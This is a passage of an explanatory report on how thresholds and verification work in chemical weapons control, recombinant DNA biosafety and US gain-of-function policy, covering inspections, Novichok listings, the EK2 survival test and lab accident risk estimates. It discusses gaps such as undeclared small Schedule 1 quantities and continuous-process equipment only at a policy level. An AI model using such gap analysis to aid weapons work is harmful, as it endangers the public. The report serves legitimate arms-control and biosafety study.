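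The treaty reflects chemical companies' concerns. The OPCW must use the least intrusive method that works, ask only for the data it needs, and protect confidential information. Inspectors may look at a reaction vessel from outside but have no automatic right to look inside, which also suits a company that wants to protect the details of its process.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association lobbied the US Senate to approve the treaty in 1997, warning that American companies could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out. The warning had some basis, because from 2000 the treaty barred members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26.

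The industry's support eased the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspectors may learn too much. The secrets at risk in civilian factories were mainly commercial, and companies could help negotiate rules to protect them. These protections meant weaker checks at some sites. Inspections were also phased in. Under the American rule published in the Federal Register (1999), inspections of plants making unlisted organic chemicals began only in April 2000.

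### What the thresholds miss

A laboratory that makes less than 100 g of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine does not have to declare them to the OPCW. This exemption saves universities and hospitals a lot of paperwork, but it means the OPCW cannot fully check whether a country stays under the national ceiling of one tonne. If 1,000 laboratories each made 90 g, 90 kg would go undeclared. That is a small amount for an army but far more than an assassin or a terrorist group needs, so the thresholds guard mainly against a state rebuilding an arsenal.

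Chemicals outside the Convention's three schedules can also be weapons. The OPCW found that the Syrian air force had attacked Syrians with chlorine, an unscheduled chemical that water companies use as a disinfectant. Chlorine is inorganic, so the rule for unscheduled organic chemicals does not cover it either. Using it as a weapon was still illegal because the Convention's ban depends on the purpose for which a chemical is used.

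The Convention sets its production thresholds by annual tonnage but limits Schedule 1 equipment by vessel volume, a measure that works best when a vessel makes one batch at a time. In a continuous process, ingredients flow in and products flow out continuously. A one-litre vessel that renews its contents every ten minutes handles 144 litres in a day, more than a 100-litre vessel filled once. The negotiators foresaw this and barred continuous production at the main Schedule 1 facility. Elsewhere, small and flexible equipment makes size a less reliable sign of what a plant can do, which is a form of threshold drift.

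### Adding the Novichok agents

Soviet chemists developed the nerve agents known as Novichoks during the Cold War, and a former Soviet scientist revealed the programme in the early 1990s. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not include Novichoks in its lists of controlled chemicals, and for over two decades after the treaty took effect no government got them added.

In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok in Salisbury, England. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after contact with the agent. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, from October 2026, blames Russia, which denies responsibility.

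Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1, and Russia proposed its own additions. In November 2019 the member states adopted both proposals by consensus. This was the first time they had added chemicals to the schedules, and the change took effect on 7 June 2020. The OPCW (2020) told members that the existing declaration rules for Schedule 1 would apply to the new entries.

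Changing the convention's lists of chemicals takes about a year if every stage uses its full time, even when nobody objects. The OPCW's head must evaluate a proposal within 60 days of receiving it, and its Executive Council must make a recommendation within 90 days of the same date. Every member then has 90 days to object. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after members learn of the approval. Some entries cover whole families of related molecules to avoid repeating the process for every variant.

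Even a listing that covers a family of chemicals can leave out related agents. In August 2020, two months after the new entries took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned. The OPCW reported that the substance resembled the newly listed agents but was not on the list. Russia denies responsibility for that attack as well. The purpose-based ban covered this substance, as it had covered the agent used in Salisbury before it was listed. The listing added declaration and inspection duties, which help monitor declared factories but can do little about a secret laboratory.

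### The dispute over incapacitating agents

The treaty allows police to use tear gas but bans its use as a method of warfare. States must declare which riot-control chemicals they hold, but not how much of each. An inspector who finds a full warehouse therefore has no threshold to compare it with, and legality depends on who uses the chemical and where.

The exemption for law enforcement covers more than tear gas. In October 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic-like chemical into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding hundreds of hostages. This ended the siege, but more than 120 hostages died, most from the effects of the gas. Some governments argued that a state could lawfully use chemicals that act on the brain against criminals or terrorists. Opponents replied that nobody can control the dose in a crowded room, and that a police stockpile would give an army a ready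 source of weapons.

The treaty's wording allows both readings. It permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control", which suggests that riot control is only one example. But the type and quantity of chemicals must also suit the purpose, which is hard to argue for a chemical that kills a large share of the people it is meant to rescue. In December 2021 the member states decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that spraying such chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement. Russia and China voted against. The decision establishes the majority's interpretation but sets no quantity for inspectors to measure.

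In November 2026, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Ukraine concluded in a published national report that Russia was using riot-control agents, such as tear gas, on the battlefield. The British statement says OPCW staff confirmed that the report's methodology met their standards. Britain wants the OPCW to independently identify those responsible. Russia denies using banned weapons.

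### The record since 1997

The treaty's clearest success is the destruction of declared weapons. In July 2023, the OPCW (2024) verified that the United States had destroyed the world's last declared stockpile. This was 16 years after the original 2007 deadline, but inspectors could count each weapon and watch it through to destruction.

Inspectors could not count weapons that a state had hidden. Syria joined the convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a chemical attack near Damascus that killed more than 1,000 people by American estimates. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. The OPCW later found that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine, and in 2021 the member states suspended Syria's voting rights.

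The evidence improved after Bashar al-Assad lost power in 2024. Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons* reports that the new government has handed over more than 100,000 documents and given the OPCW access to records and witnesses. The member states restored Syria's rights in July 2026. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 chemical bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions they had verified as destroyed since 2014. Sabrina Dallafior, who became head of the OPCW in July, said in October that finding and securing any remaining weapons was urgent.

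Any member of the treaty can request a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site anywhere on another member's territory. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. If the two sides disagree about the site's boundary, settling it can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive. Meanwhile, they watch the exits and record vehicles leaving. The host can restrict what inspectors see inside the site under rules called managed access.

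No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that asks for one may have to reveal intelligence, and will look foolish if the team finds nothing. The target may also demand an inspection in return. Nobody can tell from this record how much the threat of inspection has deterred violations. The right to request one probably becomes harder to invoke the longer it goes unused.

Routine factory inspections continue, but funding limits them. In a November 2026 statement, Britain welcomed the return to 241 industry inspections in the 2027 budget. But that month, TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reported that members still owed about 20 million euros, a quarter of the year's budget. Dallafior asked all divisions to pause their operations from 1 December while they reviewed their plans for 2027.

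### Artificial intelligence and the schedules

Software that predicts how molecules behave can help chemists find medicines, but it can also suggest poisons. *Morocco to host talks on 'worrying' prospect of AI chemical weapons* (Stickings, 2024) describes an experiment two years earlier in which an AI system proposed 40,000 potentially toxic substances in six hours. The system made none of them, so the experiment gives little evidence of how many would work as weapons or how easily anyone could produce them. But it shows why a list that can take a year to change may fall behind. The purpose-based ban would cover any of the 40,000 that someone tried to use as a weapon.

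Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, told experts in Berlin in June 2024 that AI posed a "high risk" and was perhaps the most worrying of the new technologies. That October, the OPCW held a conference on AI in Rabat. It also started an AI Research Challenge to find ways to use AI in its own work (OPCW, 2024). In *The 30th Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), the Republic of Korea also describes AI as having a dual nature, with benefits for peaceful chemistry and verification.

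When Dallafior took office in July 2026, she said the organisation needed to update its monitoring and verification tools to keep pace with AI, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. Britain has called for substantial reform of verification at the treaty's next review conference, in 2028, and warned that AI may change the risk of chemical weapons spreading. Neither has proposed a new threshold. The existing thresholds still apply to chemicals made with the help of AI, but they take effect only when a plant produces a chemical in quantity, not when someone designs it on a computer.

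## Recombinant DNA: the 1974 moratorium and the survival test that replaced it

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from two different species, join the pieces, and grow the result in bacteria. They called the joined molecule recombinant DNA. One of its pieces, the vector, can copy itself inside a cell. The vector usually comes from a virus or a plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from the chromosome. The bacterium that receives the molecule, called the host, passes on copies as it multiplies.

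Most laboratories used *Escherichia coli* as the host. Strains of this species live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Biologists feared that an escaped bacterium could spread antibiotic resistance or genes from a cancer-causing virus. They wanted to prevent accidents in their own work, whereas the arms treaties were meant to protect against a rival's intentions.

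### The letter of July 1974

Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards of recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, chaired the resulting committee. He had already given up a plan to put DNA from a tumour virus into bacteria. Time's *Doomsday* recounts that he was shocked that some of the scientists requesting plasmids planned the same experiment.

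Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already carry, or building plasmids with new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to plasmids or to other viral DNA that copies itself.

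The letter advised only caution about joining animal DNA to plasmids or to the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. It conceded that the concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting.

According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested the moratorium, but everyone observed it. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this means that there were no known violations. Scientists also gave up fairly little by complying, since the pause lasted only seven months and did not restrict other gene-splicing work.

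### What the Asilomar conference decided

In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that most of the work should resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk. The precautions would start strict and change as knowledge improved.

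The participants sorted experiments into four risk levels, from minimal to high. They still wanted to defer cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

They could allow the rest partly because the meeting had increased support for the idea that, besides building better laboratories, biologists could breed bacteria and vectors that could not live outside them. Berg and colleagues expected this to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude".

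### Two scales of containment

The National Institutes of Health issued its guidelines in June 1976. They graded laboratories from P1 to P4, as described in the agency's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976).

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice on an open bench |
| P2 | Restricted access during experiments; safety cabinets for work that produces much airborne spray |
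| P3 | Separation from public areas; inward airflow; all work with open vessels in cabinets |
| P4 | An isolated facility with airlocks, showers, gas-tight glove cabinets, and treatment of air and waste |

A small P4 facility cost about $750,000, and fewer than 30 American sites had the potential to qualify. In 1978 a Harvard group travelled to Porton Down, a British government laboratory, to use its high-containment rooms for work on the human insulin gene.

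A second scale graded the bacteria and their vectors. All three levels used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not normally settle in the human bowel.

| Level | What the host and vector had to show |
|---|---|
| EK1 | Standard K-12 with a vector that does not readily spread |
| EK2 | Laboratory tests showing that the inserted DNA persists in no more than one cell in 100 million |
| EK3 | The same containment, confirmed in animals, including humans or primates, and in other relevant environments |

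Each experiment needed a level on both scales, and *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) lists the combinations. An unsorted mixture of plant DNA required P2 and EK1, and one of bird DNA required P3 and EK2. Primate DNA, which was more likely to carry viruses that infect people, required P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. If a biologist purified a harmless fragment of bird DNA to 99%, the laboratory could lower either requirement by one step.

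The guidelines still prohibited some experiments outright, including cloning genes for botulinum toxin and releasing recombinant organisms into the environment.

### The one-in-100-million test

Under the EK2 criterion for plasmids, as stated in *Appendix I* of a later edition of the guidelines, no more than one host cell in 100 million may perpetuate a cloned DNA fragment under laboratory conditions designed to represent the natural environment. The test covers survival of the DNA as well as the cell, because a dying bacterium may already have passed its plasmid to a hardier bacterium.

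A biologist can measure this by giving the vector a marker, such as antibiotic resistance. She counts the cells, exposes them to the test conditions, and spreads them on a plate where only bacteria with the marker can form colonies. Three colonies from a billion cells would be a passing rate.

Testing a strain against the threshold takes very little material. If the true survival rate were exactly one in 100 million, the threshold itself, a sample of 300 million cells would show no survivors only about 5% of the time. A sample with none is therefore good evidence that the strain passes. At a billion cells per millilitre, a typical density for a dense culture, that sample occupies 0.3 ml. It is harder to establish that the test conditions resemble a sewer or a human gut closely enough.

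To meet the criterion, designers combined several defects. If each of two independent defects reverses in one cell in 10,000, both reverse in one cell in 100 million. Roy Curtiss's laboratory in Alabama built a strain called χ1776 this way. It needs an ingredient for its cell wall that it cannot make and would rarely find in nature, and bile salts kill it.

Developers submitted their data to the NIH advisory committee, which evaluated the data and made a recommendation to the NIH director. By January 1977 the director had certified χ1776 with either of two plasmids, and one system based on a virus that infects bacteria. Singer reports that nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system.

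The survival test replaced a yes-or-no question about an experiment with a condition that biologists could work to meet. Certifying an EK2 strain opened a group of experiments to any laboratory with the right facilities. Where no suitable strain existed, the moratorium continued in practice, as NIH director Donald Fredrickson acknowledged about experiments that required EK3. The scheme therefore gave researchers who wanted to go faster a reason to develop safer bacteria.

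Survival is only a proxy for danger. A strain that passes the survival test may carry a harmless gene or a very harmful one, so the guidelines also had to classify the inserted DNA.

### Why volume mattered too

The expected number of surviving escapees is

E = N × p × s

N is the number of cells in the culture, p is the share that leaves the laboratory, and s is the share of those that survive. Suppose a culture contains a billion cells per millilitre and an accident washes 1% of it down a drain.

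| Culture | Cells spilled | Survivors at 1 in 10,000 | Survivors at 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ml | 1 billion | 100,000 | 10 |
| 10 litres | 100 billion | 10 million | 1,000 |
| 1,000 litres | 10 trillion | 1 billion | 100,000 |

The survival test limits the proportion of organisms that survive, so without a limit on volume, larger cultures can cancel its benefit. A 1,000-litre tank of the safer strain releases as many survivors as a 100 ml flask of a strain that survives 10,000 times as often. The 1976 guidelines kept the 10-litre limit for recombinants known to make harmful products, but the advisory committee could grant exceptions for work of direct benefit to society. Some investigators objected that special equipment could safely contain larger volumes.

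The NIH's impact statement included a similar calculation for a hypothetical low-risk experiment. It gave an organism a 1 in 100 chance of escaping, a 1 in 10,000 chance of then surviving, and a 1 in a million chance of establishing itself, or one in a trillion overall. One litre at the density above contains a trillion cells, so the expected number of established organisms is one. The NIH had no data on the later steps towards harm and assumed for the illustration that each was certain, which makes this a worst case.

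Even established bacteria might die out, because foreign DNA usually slows growth. By the statement's calculation, a strain growing 10% slower than its natural competitor would fall from 90% of a population to one in a million in 207 generations. A gene for antibiotic resistance could instead give a strain an advantage wherever people used the antibiotic, and the 1974 letter had listed such genes for that reason.

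### How the rules loosened

The NIH first relaxed the guidelines substantially in revisions that took effect in January 1979. A year later, it allowed most K-12 experiments at the lowest level, P1, with EK1 bacteria. In 1981 it exempted most of them from the guidelines, and in 1982 it replaced the remaining prohibitions with case-by-case review. It also began approving larger volumes, including for the production of human insulin. Separate rules for large-scale work still applied above ten litres.

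Evidence supported these changes. At a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in gut infections concluded that inserted DNA was very unlikely to turn the K-12 strain of E. coli into an epidemic pathogen. The strain had lived in laboratories for decades, and volunteers who swallowed it soon stopped excreting it. The same year, biologists discovered that many animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove. These interruptions make it less likely that a random piece of animal DNA will produce a working protein in bacteria.

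The NIH also tested one of the original fears directly by putting DNA from polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, into K-12 and giving the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. The live bacteria carrying viral DNA in plasmids did not infect the mice with polyoma. Some other preparations of the cloned DNA did, though far less efficiently than the virus itself.

This evidence is strong for K-12, the host that most of the relaxations covered, but weaker for other hosts. A single mouse virus also cannot represent all viruses. The absence of any known illness adds only a little support, because the guidelines had kept laboratories from trying the most worrying experiments.

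### The critics

Some critics objected that scientists were regulating themselves. The 14-member advisory committee of July 1976 was almost entirely scientists and physicians, with one professor of public affairs. Curtiss was a member, although his own strain needed the committee's approval. Defenders could point to a public hearing in February 1976 and to changes that followed, such as the NIH's higher requirements for DNA from bacteria that do not naturally exchange genes with *E. coli*. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, also intervened and halted the riskier work there for several months.

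The guidelines also left out much of industry. At first they bound only NIH-supported research, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) notes. By January 1977 several other agencies, including the Department of Defense, had applied them to their grantees, but private companies complied voluntarily. A federal committee recommended legislation in March 1977, but Congress never passed any. Companies had reasons to cooperate, including the prospect of a stricter law, but the NIH could not threaten to withdraw funding from companies it did not fund.

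Scientists disagreed about the risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Promise and Hazards of Recombinant DNA Research* (1976) described three schools of thought and compared transplanting genes with splitting atoms. Those who thought the guidelines too weak opposed using any strain of a species that lives in people. They also worried that nobody could recall an organism once it had spread, and the NIH conceded that a cancer-causing organism might go unnoticed for years. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to believe that the letter had exaggerated the danger.

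Later evidence supports Watson's view of ordinary K-12 experiments. But the scientists of 1974 did not have that evidence, and planning how to get it was worth a seven-month pause. The years of costly containment that followed are harder to justify, although the rules loosened as results came in. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* describes the meeting's broader implications as still controversial.

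### Why checking was easy

Few laboratories could do this work in 1974, and most academic biologists in the United States depended on NIH money. Grant applicants had to describe their containment, local committees certified the facilities, and an institution that broke the rules could lose its funding. Biologists also wanted to publish, and the guidelines recommended that papers describe the containment used. The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe hardly arose, because the scheme included no rival state with a reason to hide its work, and inspectors had few military secrets to learn.

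In 1977 biologists at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules by cloning the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified plasmid. *Science* reported the episode that autumn.

Checking for escaped organisms would have been much harder. The National Institutes of Health said that instruments easily detect radioactive materials, but that no simple general method could pick out an escaped recombinant organism among natural microbes. The system therefore relied on checking strains and laboratories before an experiment began. Later pauses on pathogen research had no comparable number to check.

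### The Soviet weapons programme

The moratorium and the survival test did not apply to a government that wanted dangerous organisms. In July 1975 the US arms control agency's chief lawyer told David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, that the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect that year, prohibited making recombinant DNA for weapons.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Scientists who worked in the programme later said it developed antibiotic-resistant strains of plague and anthrax, work close to the first type of experiment that Berg's committee had asked colleagues to defer. Soviet biologists had attended Asilomar, but the conference could not bind their government.

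The survival test could not have restrained a weapons programme, because a weapon designer wants microbes that survive. Fermenter volume would have been a more useful quantity to check. A Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, had 20,000-litre fermenters, each 2,000 times the NIH limit of 10 litres, but foreign inspectors could not enter it.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. They learned much more about the Soviet biological weapons programme after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989.

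## Gain-of-function research: pauses without a number

Gain-of-function research changes an infectious agent or toxin so that it causes worse disease, spreads more easily or infects new species. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre, lists the usual aims as predicting how viruses will evolve, designing vaccines and preparing for outbreaks. Most such changes threaten nobody, and the disputes concern a small group of experiments, mainly on influenza and coronaviruses, that might produce a strain able to start a pandemic.

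Biologists who spliced genes in the 1970s could check a bacterial strain against a survival rate of one in 100 million before starting an experiment. Gain-of-function research has no equivalent number. Since 2014 the US government has written five tests for deciding which work to stop or review, and each relies on a judgment of what an experiment will produce.

### From the flu researchers' pause to the executive order

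In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, found that altered H5N1 bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for people in flu research. A US government advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details. In January 2012, amid public alarm, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on such work, which they later extended to a year. The pause gave governments time to write rules, but it did not keep the results secret, because the board reversed its advice and both papers appeared in full before the pause ended.

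The next pause followed mistakes at American government laboratories in the summer of 2014. Dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, the agency admitted shipping a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers found forgotten smallpox vials on the NIH campus. These incidents weakened the claim that the best laboratories do not make such errors, although none arose from a gain-of-function experiment. In October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS.

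The pause halted 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. Officials had therefore stopped much work they wanted to continue, including efforts to find animals in which to test MERS treatments.

The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when its parent department adopted a review framework. Under the framework, NIH staff referred the riskiest proposals to a departmental committee, which had reviewed only three projects by early 2023. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the department had not explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant in the framework's test. The low count may therefore reflect how staff interpreted the phrase as well as how little of this research existed.

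Covid-19 made the issue more pressing, because the pandemic began in Wuhan, where a coronavirus laboratory had received NIH money through an American non-profit, EcoHealth Alliance. In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy, which NIH planned to apply from 6 May 2025. COGR, an association of American research institutions, complained that the policy "vastly expands" the agents and experiments that need review.

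The policy never took effect, because on 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. NIH's *Implementation Update* told researchers to pause work that met the order's definition until a new policy, due within 120 days, arrived. In June a second notice, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), ordered them to terminate or suspend that work. Researchers had until 30 June to report it, including unfunded collaborations. That was 13 days' notice, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. The US agriculture department sent its grantees similar instructions, according to the University of Maine. *Nature* reported in July that NIH had flagged more than 40 projects, some of them on tuberculosis.

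| Measure | Work it covered | Projects known to be affected |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' pause, 2012–13 | Work producing H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals | No published count |
| US funding pause, 2014–17 | Work "reasonably anticipated" to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the airways | 21, of which ten later received exemptions |
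| Review framework, 2017 | Work reasonably anticipated to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that is likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | Three reviewed by early 2023 |
| 2024 policy | Listed agents combined with listed types of experiment, or work reasonably anticipated to enhance a pathogen with pandemic potential | None |
| Executive order, May 2025 | Work that seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes and could have significant consequences for society | More than 40 flagged |
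| Policy of July 2026 | The same, plus work with a "substantial risk" of such an outcome | Flagged projects remained paused |

### The policy of July 2026

The replacement came more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The ban applies to work that could produce one of seven outcomes:

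1. making an agent more harmful;
2. weakening immunity or a vaccine against it;
3. making it resist treatment or evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

A footnote extends the first outcome to mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, points out that most of the seven categories date from a 2004 report on dual-use biology.

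The ban applies only if the work involves an outcome on the list and could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. For example, adapting a harmless virus to grow in mice changes its host range, but the ban does not cover this work unless the result could do damage on that scale.

Earlier policies relied more on lists. A 2012 policy covered 15 agents and toxins and seven types of experiment, so a grants officer could rule out most proposals by checking the name of the agent. The new policy covers any biological agent. This avoids the problem with the Novichok nerve agents, which were missing from the chemical weapons schedules for decades, but it requires far more judgment.

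Research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed outcome is ineligible for federal funding. Research that only has the potential to do so, meaning that experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", may be funded if an independent panel finds that the ban does not cover it. The policy gives no percentage for "substantial" or "non-trivial", so one reviewer might put the boundary between the two classes at 5% and another at 50%. A law firm's summary on Mondaq calls the distinction critical and advises institutions to prepare procedures they can defend.

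Purely computational research remains eligible unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. The ban applies when somebody proposes to build or modify an agent designed on a computer, so the main restriction, like the thresholds for chemical factories, begins with production. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration chose to monitor the use of AI in biology and did not change its funding.

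The government relies on written statements to enforce the policy. Researchers must declare whether a proposal falls into either class, and their institution must certify the answer. The review panel may audit up to 25% of negative declarations each year. If it audits a random quarter, it has a 25% chance of selecting any given false declaration and a 68% chance of selecting at least one of four from the same institution. To catch a false declaration they have selected, the auditors must still recognise the problem from the documents.

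A researcher whose project may have become restricted research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Institutions also risk claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from those who obtain money by false statements.

The document's opening section gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, but a later section gives them 120. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) adopts the shorter period, which ended on 17 November, and says that flagged projects must stay paused until NIH has its own rules. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, showed no such guidance as of 16 November. The guidance may have come out on 17 November or later.

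### Reactions to the policy

The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad definitions would hinder infectious disease research. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar worries about outbreak preparedness.

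Some people who favour tighter rules also disliked the wording. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), which reproduces the start of an article in *Science*, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long advocated stricter controls, as saying the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, believed the policy was meant to discourage infectious-disease research generally.

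Wain-Hobson rejects that charge because the NIH funds infectious-disease research and has no reason to suppress it. But vague rules with heavy penalties can discourage lawful work even when nobody intends them to. He welcomes the policy partly because it makes lead researchers, who understand the science best, responsible for judging their own projects. Audits matter because these researchers also have the most to lose from an unfavourable judgment.

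NIH director Jay Bhattacharya stressed in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the government had never before explicitly prohibited this research. In a newspaper article, he compared the care he expects of biologists with that of Enrico Fermi, who calculated before starting the first nuclear chain reaction that it would not blow up Chicago. Fermi could calculate this because he had measured how neutrons behaved in his materials, but a biologist planning to alter a virus has no comparable way to calculate how the result would spread among people.

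### Why animal results make a poor threshold

A limit on yield can work because a designer can estimate the size of an explosion in advance, but researchers learn how well an altered virus spreads or how often it kills only after they have made it. A number could still tell them when to stop. In 2016 the NIH accepted such a condition on EcoHealth's grant for work in Wuhan, under which the researchers would stop and tell the agency if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent.

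In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with one altered virus had become sicker than mice infected with the original. EcoHealth replied that it had included the data in a 2018 progress report. It also argued that the figures counted viral genetic material, not growth of live virus, and that the difference between the two viruses had disappeared by the end of the experiment. The two sides could dispute what to measure and when, even with an agreed number.

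Small samples add random error. Suppose each animal exposed to a virus has a 75% chance of catching it, and a laboratory exposes four. All four will catch it 32% of the time, and two or fewer will catch it 26% of the time. Two laboratories could therefore report very different results for the same virus even if they used identical methods, and in practice laboratories' methods differ.

Regulators also have to choose a baseline. In 2022 researchers at Boston University described a hybrid of the original 2020 strain of the Covid-19 virus and the newer omicron variant. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice infected with it, while the original strain killed all of them and omicron killed none. The university said the hybrid was less dangerous than the original, but critics compared it with omicron and saw an increase in danger. The mice were also a poor guide to lethality in people, since the original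 strain killed only around 1% of the people it infected.

Animal studies give some information about how flu spreads between people. *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* (Buhnerkempe et al., 2015) compared flu strains and found that airborne spread between ferrets explained about two-thirds of the variation in spread between people. This result helps scientists rank flu strains, but it leaves wide uncertainty about any single strain and does not apply to other viruses.

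Lethality is hard to measure even in human cases. About half of the people with confirmed H5N1 infections worldwide since 2003 have died, yet the United States recorded 70 cases and one death between early 2024 and mid-2025. The strains differed, and American officials tested many farm workers with mild symptoms, whose infections other countries might have missed.

The rules for ordering synthetic DNA do include a number. According to Harvard Medical School, the US government required suppliers to screen orders of at least 200 base pairs, the units of DNA length, from April 2025, with the threshold falling to 50 in October 2026. Suppliers know exactly how long an order is, but they still have to judge whether its sequence is dangerous.

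### Estimates of accident probability

Regulators could instead cap the risk, for example by refusing to fund work whose chance of causing a pandemic exceeds some value per laboratory-year, meaning one laboratory working for one year. The basic calculation is

P = i × s

Here i is the chance that somebody in the laboratory becomes infected during the year, and s is the chance that this infection starts a pandemic.

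In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) estimated a 0.2% chance of a laboratory-acquired infection per laboratory-year, based on four recorded infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years at American high-containment laboratories. They assumed a 5% to 60% chance that such an infection would spread widely. Multiplying the two gives about a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year, from which they calculated an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

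Fouchier replied in 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He argued that average figures did not apply to his laboratory, which used sealed cabinets and vaccinated staff, and estimated the frequency at less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. Klotz and Sylvester's earlier estimate, in *The unacceptable risks of a man-made pandemic* (2012), was for escapes, most of which would not cause a pandemic.

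| Estimate | Event | Chance per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|
| Klotz and Sylvester | Escape of a pathogen | 0.3% |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | Pandemic | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Fouchier | Pandemic | Less than 1 in 33 billion |

With 42 laboratories, the figure of 0.3% implies an 80% chance of at least one escape within 13 years.

The two pandemic estimates differ by a factor of at least three million, mostly because of their assumptions about safeguards. The accident records explain little of the gap, since four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.5%, a tenfold range. Six safeguards that each cut the risk tenfold would together cut it a millionfold if they failed independently, but one badly trained worker or one faulty maintenance contract can defeat several at once. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that Fouchier had no data to support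 the size of his reductions. Their own estimate uses data, but it applies an average across many kinds of laboratory to a few unusually well-protected ones.

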